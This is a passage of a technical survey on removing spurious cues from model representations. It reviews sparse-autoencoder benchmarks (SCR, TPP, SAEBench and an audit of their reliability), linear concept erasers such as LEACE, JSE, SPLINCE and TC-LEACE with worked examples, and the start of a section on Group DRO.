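In the version closest to SHIFT, Karvonen and colleagues use a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to judge the $N$ latents with the largest attributions to the biased probe. For each latent, the prompt contains the five passages that activate it most strongly, out of 10,000 random web texts, and the five tokens it promotes most. The model rates how strongly the latent relates to each named concept from 0 to 4. It often gave 0 to related latents, so the experimenters counted any score of 1 or more as a relation. They also labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the prompt where their ratings differed from the model's. Agreement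 was then moderate at best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

The version that takes less compute omits the judge. The experimenters train another probe to predict gender and ablate the $N$ latents with the largest attributions to that probe. This requires cue labels, which SHIFT does not need. It also requires disambiguating data, because a gender probe trained on the ambiguous set would be the same as the biased probe. SHIFT was designed for users who lack such data. These requirements hardly matter for grading SAEs, and scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81.

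The last step is to set the chosen latents to zero, leave the probe as it is and measure its accuracy on the balanced set. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that the ablation recovers:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

An ablation that changes nothing scores 0, and one that matches a probe trained directly on the intended label scores 1. SHIFT's results on Pythia-70M, before refitting, give

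$$\frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = 0.86.$$

The same calculation for SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B gives $(76.0 - 67.7)/(95.0 - 67.7) = 0.30$. But refitting the head raised that classifier to 95.0%, which would score 1.00. SCR never refits the probe, so a low score may mean only that the old weights and threshold no longer suit the altered activations, and the SAE may still have separated gender from profession well.

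On Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues also compared their setup with the original one. The biased probe started at 59%. Ablating latents in standard SAEs at the embeddings and throughout layers 0 to 4 raised it to 88%, and a single TopK SAE at layer 4 raised it to 90%. (A TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, which replaces the L1 penalty.)

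### When the probe does not learn the cue

SCR requires a probe that has learned the cue, and on Gemma-2-2B, whether the probe learned it depended on the training settings. With a large batch size, the biased probe's predictions matched gender less than 55% of the time, so there was almost no cue to remove. With smaller batches, the probe learned a mixture of the two signals. A high learning rate made the strength and direction of the spurious correlation vary.

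Even with the chosen settings, the Gemma probe for professors and nurses mostly used profession. On the balanced set, it was 86% accurate on profession and 64% on gender. If the oracle reaches 95%, as it did in the SHIFT experiment, the gap between the probe and the oracle is nine points, so a one-point error in the measured accuracy changes the score by 0.11. Karvonen and colleagues therefore reversed the task for Gemma, ablating the latents for profession and scoring the improvement on gender. Gender accuracy rose to as much as 83%, while profession accuracy fell to 65%.

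The reversed task is just as good a test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it is an odd test of cue removal because the experimenters are deleting what the classifier was meant to use. They also selected pairs of classes for which the biased probe reached at least 60% on both labels. An average SCR score is therefore based on cases picked because there was something to repair, and it is little help in estimating how often a classifier needs repairing.

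### Targeted Probe Perturbation

Few datasets have a suitable spurious correlation, so Karvonen and colleagues designed a related metric, *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP), that doesn't need one. They choose several classes of the same kind, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. For each class, they train a probe to tell it from a mixture of the others. They then find the $N$ latents that contribute most towards class $i$ in its probe, zero them, and measure the accuracy of all the probes.

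Let $D_{ij}$ be the accuracy that the probe for class $j$ loses when the experimenters zero the latents chosen for class $i$. The score is the average loss for the intended class minus the average loss for the others:

$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname{mean}_{i}\, D_{ii} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \neq j}\, D_{ij}.$$

If zeroing each class's latents lowers its own probe's accuracy by 25 points and the other probes' accuracy by 3 points on average, TPP is 0.22. The original formula compared maxima, and a later version used means. An SAE can score badly because the chosen latents hold too little of the concept, so the probe still works without them, or because they are so entangled with the other classes that zeroing them lowers every probe's accuracy.

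TPP doesn't involve a classifier that has learned a spurious cue, so it is relevant to cue removal only if we assume that an SAE that separates dentists from attorneys will also separate a cue from a task.

### The SAEBench rankings

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) combined SCR and TPP with measures of reconstruction, interpretability and other properties, and ran them on more than 200 SAEs. Most of their conclusions concern Gemma-2-2B. Their SCR score covers four pairs of professions, with gender as the cue, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, with the reviewer's sentiment as the cue. They use the cue probe to choose latents and dropped the language-model judge because of its cost and possible biases. Their headline results come from ablating 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect.

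Matryoshka SAEs scored highest on SCR and TPP at the usual levels of sparsity, though they reconstructed activations slightly worse than some other SAEs. Their training requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger part that contains the first, and finally the whole dictionary. The early latents have to cover broad concepts because they must reconstruct the activation without the later ones. Karvonen and colleagues report that such hierarchical SAEs led by 30 to 40% on some metrics, including SCR.

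They also found that SCR scores generally fell as dictionary size increased, except for Matryoshka SAEs, whose scores generally rose. They suspect feature splitting, where a concept that takes up one latent in a small dictionary is split across several narrower latents in a large one, so ablating twenty latents would cover less of the concept. Changing the number of ablated latents didn't remove the pattern, although the older ReLU SAEs improved with size in that analysis.

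Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared on the smaller Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to that model's weaker representations of professions and demographics. SAEs with more than 400 latents active at once, far above the usual 20 to 200, did better on TPP but not on SCR, even though the two metrics are meant to measure much the same thing.

Later work has used SCR to argue for new kinds of SAE. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested boosting, which trains SAEs in sequence, each on what the previous ones failed to reconstruct. They compared eight SAEs trained this way on Pythia-70M with a single SAE of the same total size. For professors and nurses, boosting scored 0.066 and the single SAE 0.047. Boosting scored higher on all four pairs of professions they tested, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap for every pair.

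Gadgil and colleagues conclude that boosting isolates gender more effectively, but both scores are tiny. For a 31-point gap, as in the SHIFT experiment, the difference between them would equal about 0.6 percentage points of accuracy. Supporting their conclusion requires a metric that can reliably rank similar SAEs.

### Rerunning the benchmark on the same SAE

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-authored SAEBench, tested whether its metrics can do that. For one SAE, his setup gave almost the same SCR with ten ablated latents as the SAEBench team had published (0.287 against 0.284), so his results don't come from a faulty rerun.

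In one part of the audit, Chanin ran each metric five times on the same SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the runs is noise from the metric. If $s$ is the standard deviation across the runs, the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each must differ by about $3.93\,s$ to be significantly different at the 5% level. The factor is large because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$. The last column of the table applies Chanin's formula to his standard deviations.

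| Metric | Latents ablated | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 20 | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR | 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP | 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP | 20 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

With 10 or 20 latents, the smallest reliable difference in TPP is larger than the TPP score itself. SCR is less noisy, and averaging several runs would make both metrics more reliable.

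Averaging runs on one SAE doesn't account for the randomness of training the SAE, though. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, three times each, and scored them at several training checkpoints. The choice of variant explained only 9% of the variance in SCR at ten latents, while the training seed explained 45% and fluctuation between checkpoints 46%. Chanin counts any share below 10% as consistent with no detectable difference between the variants.

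SCR was better at distinguishing SAEs that were very different. On four SAEs of two architectures and two levels of sparsity, the spread in SCR between SAEs was 3.5 to 3.9 times its fluctuation between checkpoints, as long as no more than 20 latents were ablated. The ratio for automated interpretability, in which a language model tries to describe each latent, was 1.8. These results don't show that SCR ranks the SAEs correctly.

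### Scores that fall as the SAE trains

SCR and TPP can fall as an SAE trains for longer, although longer training should normally make it better. Chanin trained those four SAEs, two Matryoshka and two BatchTopK, on 1.5 billion tokens each and tracked their scores during training. BatchTopK SAEs apply the TopK rule to a whole batch of tokens at once instead of to each token. With ten latents ablated, SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 and 0.05 in total from the 100-million-token mark, where he began measuring the slopes, to the end of training. With 50 or more latents ablated, both SCR and TPP fell for all four SAEs. With up to ten ablated, TPP rose for all four. Reconstruction, sparse probing and automated interpretability all improved over the same period.

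Karvonen and colleagues had reported the opposite, that SCR improved on average throughout training. But they trained for only 200 million tokens, and SCR reached 85% of its final score within the first 20 million. A steep early rise followed by a slow decline would fit both sets of results. Chanin goes too far when he writes that the decline implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, because he left the untrained checkpoints out of this analysis. When he separately tested an SAE with random weights, it scored about zero on SCR at ten latents.

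TPP had already produced some strange results of this kind. Karvonen and colleagues found that, on the version of TPP without the language-model judge, a standard SAE did relatively well before any training, with some 9,000 latents active at once. In *SAEBench*, SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model got higher TPP scores than SAEs trained on the fully trained model. Karvonen and colleagues warned against concluding much from that comparison, because probes on the random model start from much lower accuracy.

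A falling score doesn't prove that a metric is wrong, either. Longer training might split gender across more latents, as a larger dictionary might, and the lower SCR score would then be correct. To settle this, a researcher needs to know how good the SAE is.

### Synthetic activations with a known answer

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a real language model, so Chanin used synthetic activations from SynthSAEBench-16k, which builds each activation as a sparse sum of directions from a known dictionary of 16,384 features. He trained 35 SAEs of five architectures on them. To measure each SAE's true quality, he paired its directions one to one with true directions and averaged the similarity of the pairs. He then built synthetic versions of the SCR and TPP tasks, with one feature as the task and another as the cue, and correlated each metric's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking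 by true quality. A correlation of +1 means the two rankings have the same order, and −1 means they have the reverse order.

The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, so Chanin assumed they would learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. He included TPP tasks on the rarer features as a control, since a good metric shouldn't depend on features the SAEs have too few latents to learn.

| Rank correlation with true quality | 10 latents ablated | 100 latents | 500 latents |
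|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, frequent features | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP, rare features (control) | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

At its standard setting of ten latents, TPP is unrelated to SAE quality on the features it should measure, and it tracks quality better on the control. SCR tracks quality reasonably well at ten latents, but its correlation with quality is negative by 50 latents, and at 500 better SAEs get clearly worse scores. Even at ten latents, a perfect SAE that Chanin built from the true directions had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

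The fixed number of ablations may cause this. If a perfect dictionary represents the cue with a single latent, ablating ten latents also removes nine other features, some of which the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents loses fewer useful features. Ablating more latents increases the penalty on a clean dictionary, which would explain why the correlation turns negative.

Chanin repeated the test on modified versions of the generator. SCR at ten latents correlated with quality at +0.90 when feature strengths varied more widely, and at −0.10 when features were active 1.5 times as often. He argues that this swing is too large to come from the random choice of tasks. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because each correlation rests on five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. Rank correlations over five items are very unstable. By the usual approximation, a true correlation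 of 0.65 would produce estimates anywhere from about −0.5 to nearly +1. The reversal at large $N$ is better evidence, because it comes from all 35 SAEs and three sets of tasks.

SCR's validity also depends on the batch size used to train the biased probe. In a test that included the perfect SAE and some deliberately damaged ones, SCR's correlation with true quality was +0.79 at the standard batch size of 16 and +0.54 at 64.

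### Which earlier claims the audit weakens

Chanin advises researchers to stop using either metric to evaluate SAEs. The evidence against TPP is strong. Its scores are mostly noise when researchers ablate few latents, fall with training when they ablate many, and respond to the wrong features on synthetic data. The evidence against SCR is also strong when researchers ablate 50 or more latents. It is mixed at 10 or 20, where SCR tracks quality moderately well on the standard synthetic data but a perfect SAE still scores below many imperfect ones.

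The audit most weakens claims like the boosting result of Gadgil and colleagues. They averaged over five training runs, which reduces some of the noise, but a small gain in SCR is no longer good evidence of a better SAE. SAEBench's finding that larger dictionaries isolate concepts less well is also in doubt, because it depends on ablating a fixed number of latents, and the audit shows that changing this number can reverse the ranking.

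The case for Matryoshka SAEs depends less on SCR. They also did well on other metrics, and their SCR lead was large. SAEBench reported that lead at 20 latents, where the synthetic correlation is still positive. However, Chanin's results mean that TPP no longer supports the case, and they give no reason to trust SCR to rank Matryoshka variants against each other.

The audit undermines the practice of judging an SAE's quality by how much a classifier's accuracy improves when the SAE is used to remove a cue. It doesn't affect SHIFT's own results. Marks and colleagues reported the accuracy of particular classifiers on balanced data, and the rise from 61.9% to 93.1% on Pythia-70M doesn't depend on any theory of what makes a good SAE.

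However, an evaluation that drops SCR can miss an SAE whose latents have the wrong directions. Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled the directions attached to its latents, so that ablating a latent removed the wrong thing. Its SCR score fell from 0.208 to about zero. On his preferred alternative, a suite of 113 probing datasets, the broken and intact SAEs both scored 0.881, because the suite tests only whether latents detect a concept and doesn't use their directions.

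## Erasing a concept linearly

Concept erasure uses cue labels instead of the human judgments of latents that SHIFT requires. The user computes a transformation from the activations and their cue labels. No linear classifier can recover the cue from the transformed activations, which then serve as input to a task probe.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) was an early method of this kind. The user trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then projects the activations onto the space at right angles to the classifier's weight vector. That classifier can no longer predict the concept, but a newly trained one usually can, so the user repeats the procedure until no classifier beats guessing the most common label. This can remove many dimensions. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues used INLP to remove 18 part-of-speech tags (noun, verb and so on) from one layer of BERT, a language model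 whose activations have 768 dimensions. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than chance.

Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE) uses adversarial training instead of INLP's repeated rounds. It trains a projection to remove the concept while a linear classifier is trained to recover the concept from what remains. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from biographies, RLACE came close to perfect erasure with a much smaller edit than INLP, but it was about a hundred times slower than LEACE, which computes its edit with a formula.

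### When no linear classifier can find the cue

Let $x$ be an activation and $z$ the cue label, coded 0 or 1. The activations *linearly guard* $z$ if, for any convex loss, no predictor of the form $b + w \cdot x$ has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. The logistic and squared losses are convex, so the definition covers the usual ways of fitting a linear probe. The central theorem of *LEACE* is that this condition holds exactly when every component of $x$ has zero covariance with $z$, so it can be checked without searching over all linear predictors and convex losses.

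One direction of the proof uses averages. Zero covariance means that the two cue classes have the same mean activation, since

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, z) = p(1-p)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[x \mid z=1] - \mathbb{E}[x \mid z=0]\big), \qquad p = P(z=1).$$

If the means are equal, any linear score has the same average in both classes. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. A constant prediction equal to the shared average therefore has no higher loss than the linear score.

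For the other direction, suppose that logistic regression can do no better than a constant prediction. The best constant assigns probability $p$ to every input. Since no change in the weights improves on it, the gradient of the loss at $w = 0$ must be zero. That gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = -\mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$, so the covariance must be zero.

### The least-distortion eraser

The covariance $g = \mathrm{Cov}(x, z)$ between the activation $x$ and the cue $z$ gives the direction in which the cue shifts the average activation. After a transformation $r(x) = Px + b$, the covariance with the cue is $Pg$, so $r$ erases the cue linearly exactly when $Pg = 0$. Setting $P = 0$ satisfies this condition but deletes all the other information in $x$ too. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) uses the $P$ and $b$ that satisfy the condition with the smallest average squared distance between $r(x)$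 and $x$.

The solution takes only a few lines for a cue with two values. Let $\mu$ be the mean activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed invertible. LEACE subtracts some linear function $Q(x - \mu)$, and $Pg = 0$ requires $Qg = g$. Each row $q_i$ of $Q$ can be chosen separately. It should make the variance $q_i^\top \Sigma\, q_i$ of the subtracted amount as small as possible subject to $q_i \cdot g = g_i$, and a Lagrange multiplier gives $q_i = g_i\, \Sigma^{-1}g / (g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g)$. Putting the rows together,

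$$r(x) = x - g\;\frac{g^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x - \mu)}{g^\top \Sigma^{-1} g}.$$

The numerator of the fraction is the least-squares prediction, from the activation, of how far the cue is from its average. LEACE subtracts a proportional amount along $g$, and the denominator scales the subtraction so that the covariance cancels exactly.

For a concept with several classes, $z$ becomes a vector with one entry per class, and the covariances form a matrix $\Sigma_{xz}$ with one column per class. The formula in *LEACE* is then

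$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\, P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}\, W\,(x - \mu).$$

Here $W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+}$ whitens the activations, and the superscript $+$ marks a pseudoinverse, so $W^{+}$ undoes the whitening. $P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}$ is the orthogonal projection onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening. The same transformation is optimal for every squared distance defined by an inner product. For the 18 part-of-speech tags, it removes 17 dimensions, because the label entries always sum to one.

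INLP needs many more projections because it removes the direction of the classifier's weights, which for a good classifier is roughly $\Sigma^{-1} g$, when it needs to remove $g$. These directions are the same only in special cases, so each round leaves some of the covariance behind.

### A worked example

The formula uses only the activations and the cue, not the task label. This causes problems when the cue and the label are correlated, as they are in any dataset where a spurious cue matters.

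Let the task label $y$ and the cue label $z$ each be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let them agree 90% of the time, which gives a correlation of 0.8. The activation has a core coordinate and a cue coordinate,

$$x_1 = y + n_1, \qquad x_2 = z + n_2,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are independent normal noise with variance 0.25. Each coordinate then has variance 1.25, and their covariance is 0.8. The core coordinate has covariance 1 with the task and 0.8 with the cue, so $g = (0.8,\, 1)$. The formula gives

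$$r(x) = \begin{pmatrix} x_1 \\ x_2 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}(0.26\,x_1 + 0.79\,x_2) = \begin{pmatrix} 0.79 \\ -0.26 \end{pmatrix}(x_1 - 0.8\,x_2).$$

The core coordinate's covariance with the task falls from 1 to $0.79 \times (1 - 0.64) \approx 0.29$. LEACE removes most of the task signal because the core coordinate helps predict the cue, and because $g$ points largely along the core coordinate.

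After the erasure, only the quantity $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ remains, so any later linear classifier must use it. Its noise has a standard deviation of 0.64. Its average in the direction of the correct label is only 0.2 when task and cue agree, and 1.8 when they disagree. A classifier that splits at zero therefore gets 62% of the agreeing cases and 99.8% of the disagreeing cases right. Before the erasure, a least-squares classifier on both coordinates got 99.4% and 89.9% right, respectively. LEACE thus lowered worst-group accuracy by 28 points, and the worst groups are now the common ones. A classifier that used the core coordinate alone would get 97.7% right in every group.

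With correlation $\kappa$ in place of 0.8, the core coordinate's remaining covariance with the task is

$$\frac{(1-\kappa^2)(1.25-\kappa^2)}{1.25 - 0.75\,\kappa^2}.$$

This is 0.71 at a correlation of 0.5, and 0.13 at 0.9, where the labels agree 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds. At a correlation of 1 it is zero, and the remaining quantity, $x_1 - x_2 = n_1 - n_2$, is pure noise. An eraser fitted on an ambiguous set like the one SHIFT uses therefore removes the task information along with the cue. More data of the same kind can't help, because the two covariance vectors are identical.

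The same formula works well if the user fits it on data where $y$ and $z$ are independent. There, $g = (0, 1)$, so LEACE sets the cue coordinate to its average and leaves the core coordinate unchanged. Applying this eraser to the ambiguous data makes the 97.7% classifier learnable. LEACE therefore needs cue labels on disambiguating data.

In the full Bias in Bios data, gender only partly predicts profession, and the erasure does much less harm. Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's activations for these biographies, and a profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession, measured as the root mean square over professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

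When they refitted the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1% but the gap went back up to 0.158. Refitting helped SHIFT, but here it undid about two thirds of the improvement in the gap. This is probably because linear guardedness equalises averages over all men and all women, while the gap compares men and women within one profession. A difference between male and female surgeons can remain in the activations if differences in other professions cancel it out, and a new classifier can learn to use it.

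### Estimating the task and the cue together

Joint subspace estimation (JSE) tries to separate the cue from the task using the correlated data itself. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) assume that the cue and the task lie in orthogonal directions. They fit a logistic regression for each at the same time and require the two weight vectors to be orthogonal. In the worked example, weight vectors fitted separately would each tilt about 18 degrees towards the other's axis. Because the example is symmetric, requiring a right angle between them returns both to the true axes.

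Real concepts take up more than one direction, so JSE uses two nested loops. The inner loop finds task directions and projects them out until no more qualify, which leaves a cue direction free of task information. The outer loop removes that cue direction and starts again. A direction counts as part of the cue only if it passes two statistical tests: it must predict the cue label better than a majority-class guess does, and better than it predicts the task label. INLP already used the first test. JSE adds the second, which prevents it from removing the task.

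Holstege and colleagues tested the erasers on artificial data with 20 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a correlation of 0.8 between the two features. JSE removed one cue direction and stopped, but INLP went on to remove a direction that separated the task classes better than the cue classes, after which no task information remained. Because the true features were known, they could also test how well a regression recovers each feature from the transformed data. JSE preserved the task feature, while the other erasers removed some of it. LEACE also left information about the cue feature in the data, although the cue label was no longer predictable. The remainder $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ in the worked example likewise still contains the cue coordinate.

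The same experiments covered three real datasets, with five runs each. On Waterbirds and CelebA, JSE had higher worst-group accuracy on uncorrelated test data than INLP, RLACE and LEACE, and its lead was largest when the training correlation was strong. With the other three erasers, classifiers showed the same reversal as in the worked example, doing much worse on the common kinds of image, such as landbirds on land, than on the rare ones.

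On MultiNLI, where the cue was a pair of exclamation marks at the end of the second sentence, JSE only matched LEACE and RLACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning BERT on the correlated data had made the cue and task subspaces overlap, which would violate JSE's assumption that they are orthogonal. In a further test that fits this explanation, they trained BERT only on sentence pairs without the exclamation marks. The model then had no reason to use the marks, so a good eraser should not lower its accuracy. JSE did not noticeably lower it, while the other erasers lowered it more as the correlation in the data used to fit them increased.

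JSE still needs some examples whose cue and task labels differ. If the labels are always identical, no direction can predict one better than the other, so no direction passes the second test and JSE removes nothing.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

A second repair, SPLINCE ("Simultaneous Projection for LINear concept removal and Covariance prEservation"), keeps LEACE's closed form and adds a constraint. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) require the transformed activations to have zero covariance with the cue and exactly the same covariance with the task as before. They called the method SPLICE in an early version of the paper.

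Let $t = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. The projection must send $g$ to zero and leave $t$ where it is, which is possible unless the two vectors are parallel. In the worked example, $t = (1,\, 0.8)$, and the solution is

$$r(x) = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\frac{x_1 - 0.8\,x_2}{0.36}.$$

The core coordinate's covariance with the task is 1 again, but the formula contains the quantity $x_1 - 0.8\,x_2$ that LEACE left, multiplied by a larger number. This scaled quantity averages 0.56 when task and cue agree and 5.0 when they disagree, so the rare disagreeing cases account for half of the preserved covariance. A classifier that splits at zero still gets 62% of the agreeing cases right.

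Holstege and colleagues prove a general version of this in the SPLINCE paper. If two projections send the same directions to zero, and the user refits an unregularised linear classifier to its optimum after each, the two classifiers make identical predictions. This is because each projection's output is a linear function of the other's, so a linear classifier can produce the same scores after either. For a cue with two values, LEACE and SPLINCE both remove exactly the direction $g$, so this refitting removes any advantage SPLINCE had.

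The choice between them can matter when nothing is refitted after erasure, for instance when the eraser sits inside a language model whose later layers stay fixed. It can also matter when the new classifier is trained with a penalty on large weights, because SPLINCE leaves the task signal larger, so the classifier can use it with smaller weights.

In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) compared these erasers on activations from pretrained networks without fine-tuning the networks. They reduced the activations to 128 dimensions and required each method to bring a linear measure of cue leakage below 10%. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. DIAL-Mention contains tweets, and Jigsaw contains online comments.

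| | Waterbirds | Bias in Bios | DIAL-Mention | Jigsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 56.5 | 78.8 | 39.2 | 53.3 |
| INLP | 27.9 | 59.5 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| RLACE | 14.6 | 59.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 |
| LEACE | 13.7 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| SPLINCE | 13.7 | 59.0 | 50.5 | 52.6 |
| LEACE after separating cue and task | 74.5 | 81.6 | 58.0 | 60.6 |

LEACE and SPLINCE perform almost identically, as the theorem predicts. On Waterbirds, erasing the background lowered worst-group accuracy from 56.5% to 13.7%, and on Bias in Bios, erasure lowered it by about 19 points. Plain erasure helped much only on DIAL-Mention. Fitting a linear eraser on the correlated training set may therefore make a classifier less robust.

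The last row shows that the loss is avoidable. Before erasing anything, Pont and Garth train a transformation of the activations to reduce what they call interference, measured as the fraction of one concept's predictability that disappears when LEACE erases the other. That fraction is about 0.80 in the worked example. With this separation step, LEACE did better than no erasure on all four datasets. However, the step requires both labels for the training examples, so it uses as much information as the methods that retrain a classifier with group labels.

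### Erasing within each task class

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that when cue and task are correlated, every eraser with the same goal as LEACE causes the kind of damage seen in the worked example. Suppose the average of a linear score depends only on the task label and differs by $\delta$ between the two task classes. Let $\beta$ be the difference in how often the positive task label occurs with and without the cue. The score's average then differs by $\beta\delta$ between inputs with the cue and inputs without it. Linear guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if $\beta$ is not zero, $\delta$ must be, and the score is useless for the task. Every linear score of the erased activations that is informative about the task must therefore depend on the cue within the task classes, usually in the direction that penalises the common groups.

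*Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses this problem with *task-conditional LEACE* (TC-LEACE), which removes the covariance between activation and cue separately within each task class but leaves the association that the task label itself creates. This takes at most two directions. In the worked example, only the cue coordinate varies with the cue once the task label is fixed. TC-LEACE replaces that coordinate with a multiple of the core coordinate and leaves the core coordinate unchanged, which restores accuracy to 97.7% in every group.

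*Erasing the Wrong Thing* addresses a privacy problem in which a hospital wants to share image activations for one diagnosis without revealing other facts about the patients. The paper's main test, however, is a well-known case of a spurious cue. The task is to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, and the attribute to erase is the presence of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Tubes appear in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of those also show a pneumothorax, so $\beta$ is about 0.77, close to the worked example.

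The figures below are AUROC values for RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The last two rows compare only images with the same diagnosis.

| | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
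| Chest tube given the diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube given the diagnosis, stronger of the two | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE lowers the linear probe's score by 0.176, and TC-LEACE recovers about three quarters of that loss. The errors follow the same pattern as in the worked example. Before erasure, the linear probe detected pneumothoraces with a tube better than those without. After LEACE, the order is reversed, and its AUROC against images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube is about 0.61 for cases with a tube and 0.81 for cases without.

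SPLINCE changed these results little. In follow-up tests on the X-rays, it stayed within 0.009 of LEACE for refitted linear probes. A method that predicts the activation from the attribute and subtracts the prediction did worse. It made chest tubes easier for a nonlinear probe to detect within a diagnosis than they were in the original activations, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model.

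The gain from TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also covers 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, most of them weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the task loss that came from comparing images with and without the attribute. Averaged over all pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Users can check for this problem in advance, because a formula based on the original activations predicted this part of LEACE's task loss with an $R^2$ of 0.92 to 0.96 across the CelebA pairs.

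### What a linear eraser leaves behind

Two distributions can have the same mean and still differ. Suppose a coordinate is always zero when the cue is absent, and $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability when it is present. Both means are zero, so the coordinate linearly guards the cue, but its absolute value predicts the cue perfectly. Nonlinear classifiers can also recover erased attributes from the representations of trained networks. On CelebA, *Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports that, after LEACE, linear probes predict the erased attribute in new images with AUROCs of 0.538 to 0.554, while small neural networks reach 0.863 to 0.903. The linear probes score slightly above chance because LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the eraser.

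Linear erasure can leave information about the cue that only a nonlinear function can recover. A linear probe on the last layer can't use this information, but if the eraser acts at an early layer, the later nonlinear layers may compute the cue again. Belrose and colleagues therefore propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the erasers in order, passing each layer's erased activations through the network before fitting the next eraser, because each edit changes what the later layers receive.

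Their test removed part-of-speech information from several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing the same number of random directions at every layer left the loss at 0.69, so the rise reflects the concept removed and not just the number of directions. An older closed-form eraser, SAL, raised the loss to 3.24, presumably because it damaged other information too. But part of speech is a very broad concept, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on narrower ones that check whether the model's behaviour changes as intended. They also leave open whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

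Erasers that also block nonlinear classifiers are hard to build. Kernel-based methods extend linear erasure to a chosen family of nonlinear functions, but they tend to fail against other families. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the user knows in detail how the data were generated.

The user has to name and label a cue before erasing it, so an eraser for chest tubes does not remove a hospital's text marker in the corner of the image. Even for a named cue, the most important labels may be scarce. Only 170 of the 19,237 X-rays show a tube without a pneumothorax, so in each round of testing TC-LEACE had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 such images. Among images without a pneumothorax, a linear probe detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE (AUROC 0.651) than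 after LEACE (0.608).

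## Retraining the classifier for its worst group

The rare X-rays that show a chest tube without a pneumothorax are useful even without fitting an eraser. A classifier that relies on the tube makes its mistakes on these images, so group-robust training gives them more influence, which penalizes that reliance. Group-robust methods differ in how they find these exceptions and in how much of the network they retrain.

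### Group DRO

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of the worst group. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L_g(\theta)$ for the average loss over the training examples in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Always training on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues therefore keep a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights summing to one, and solve the equivalent problem

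$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

Each training step draws an example $(x, y)$ from some group $g$ and makes two updates:

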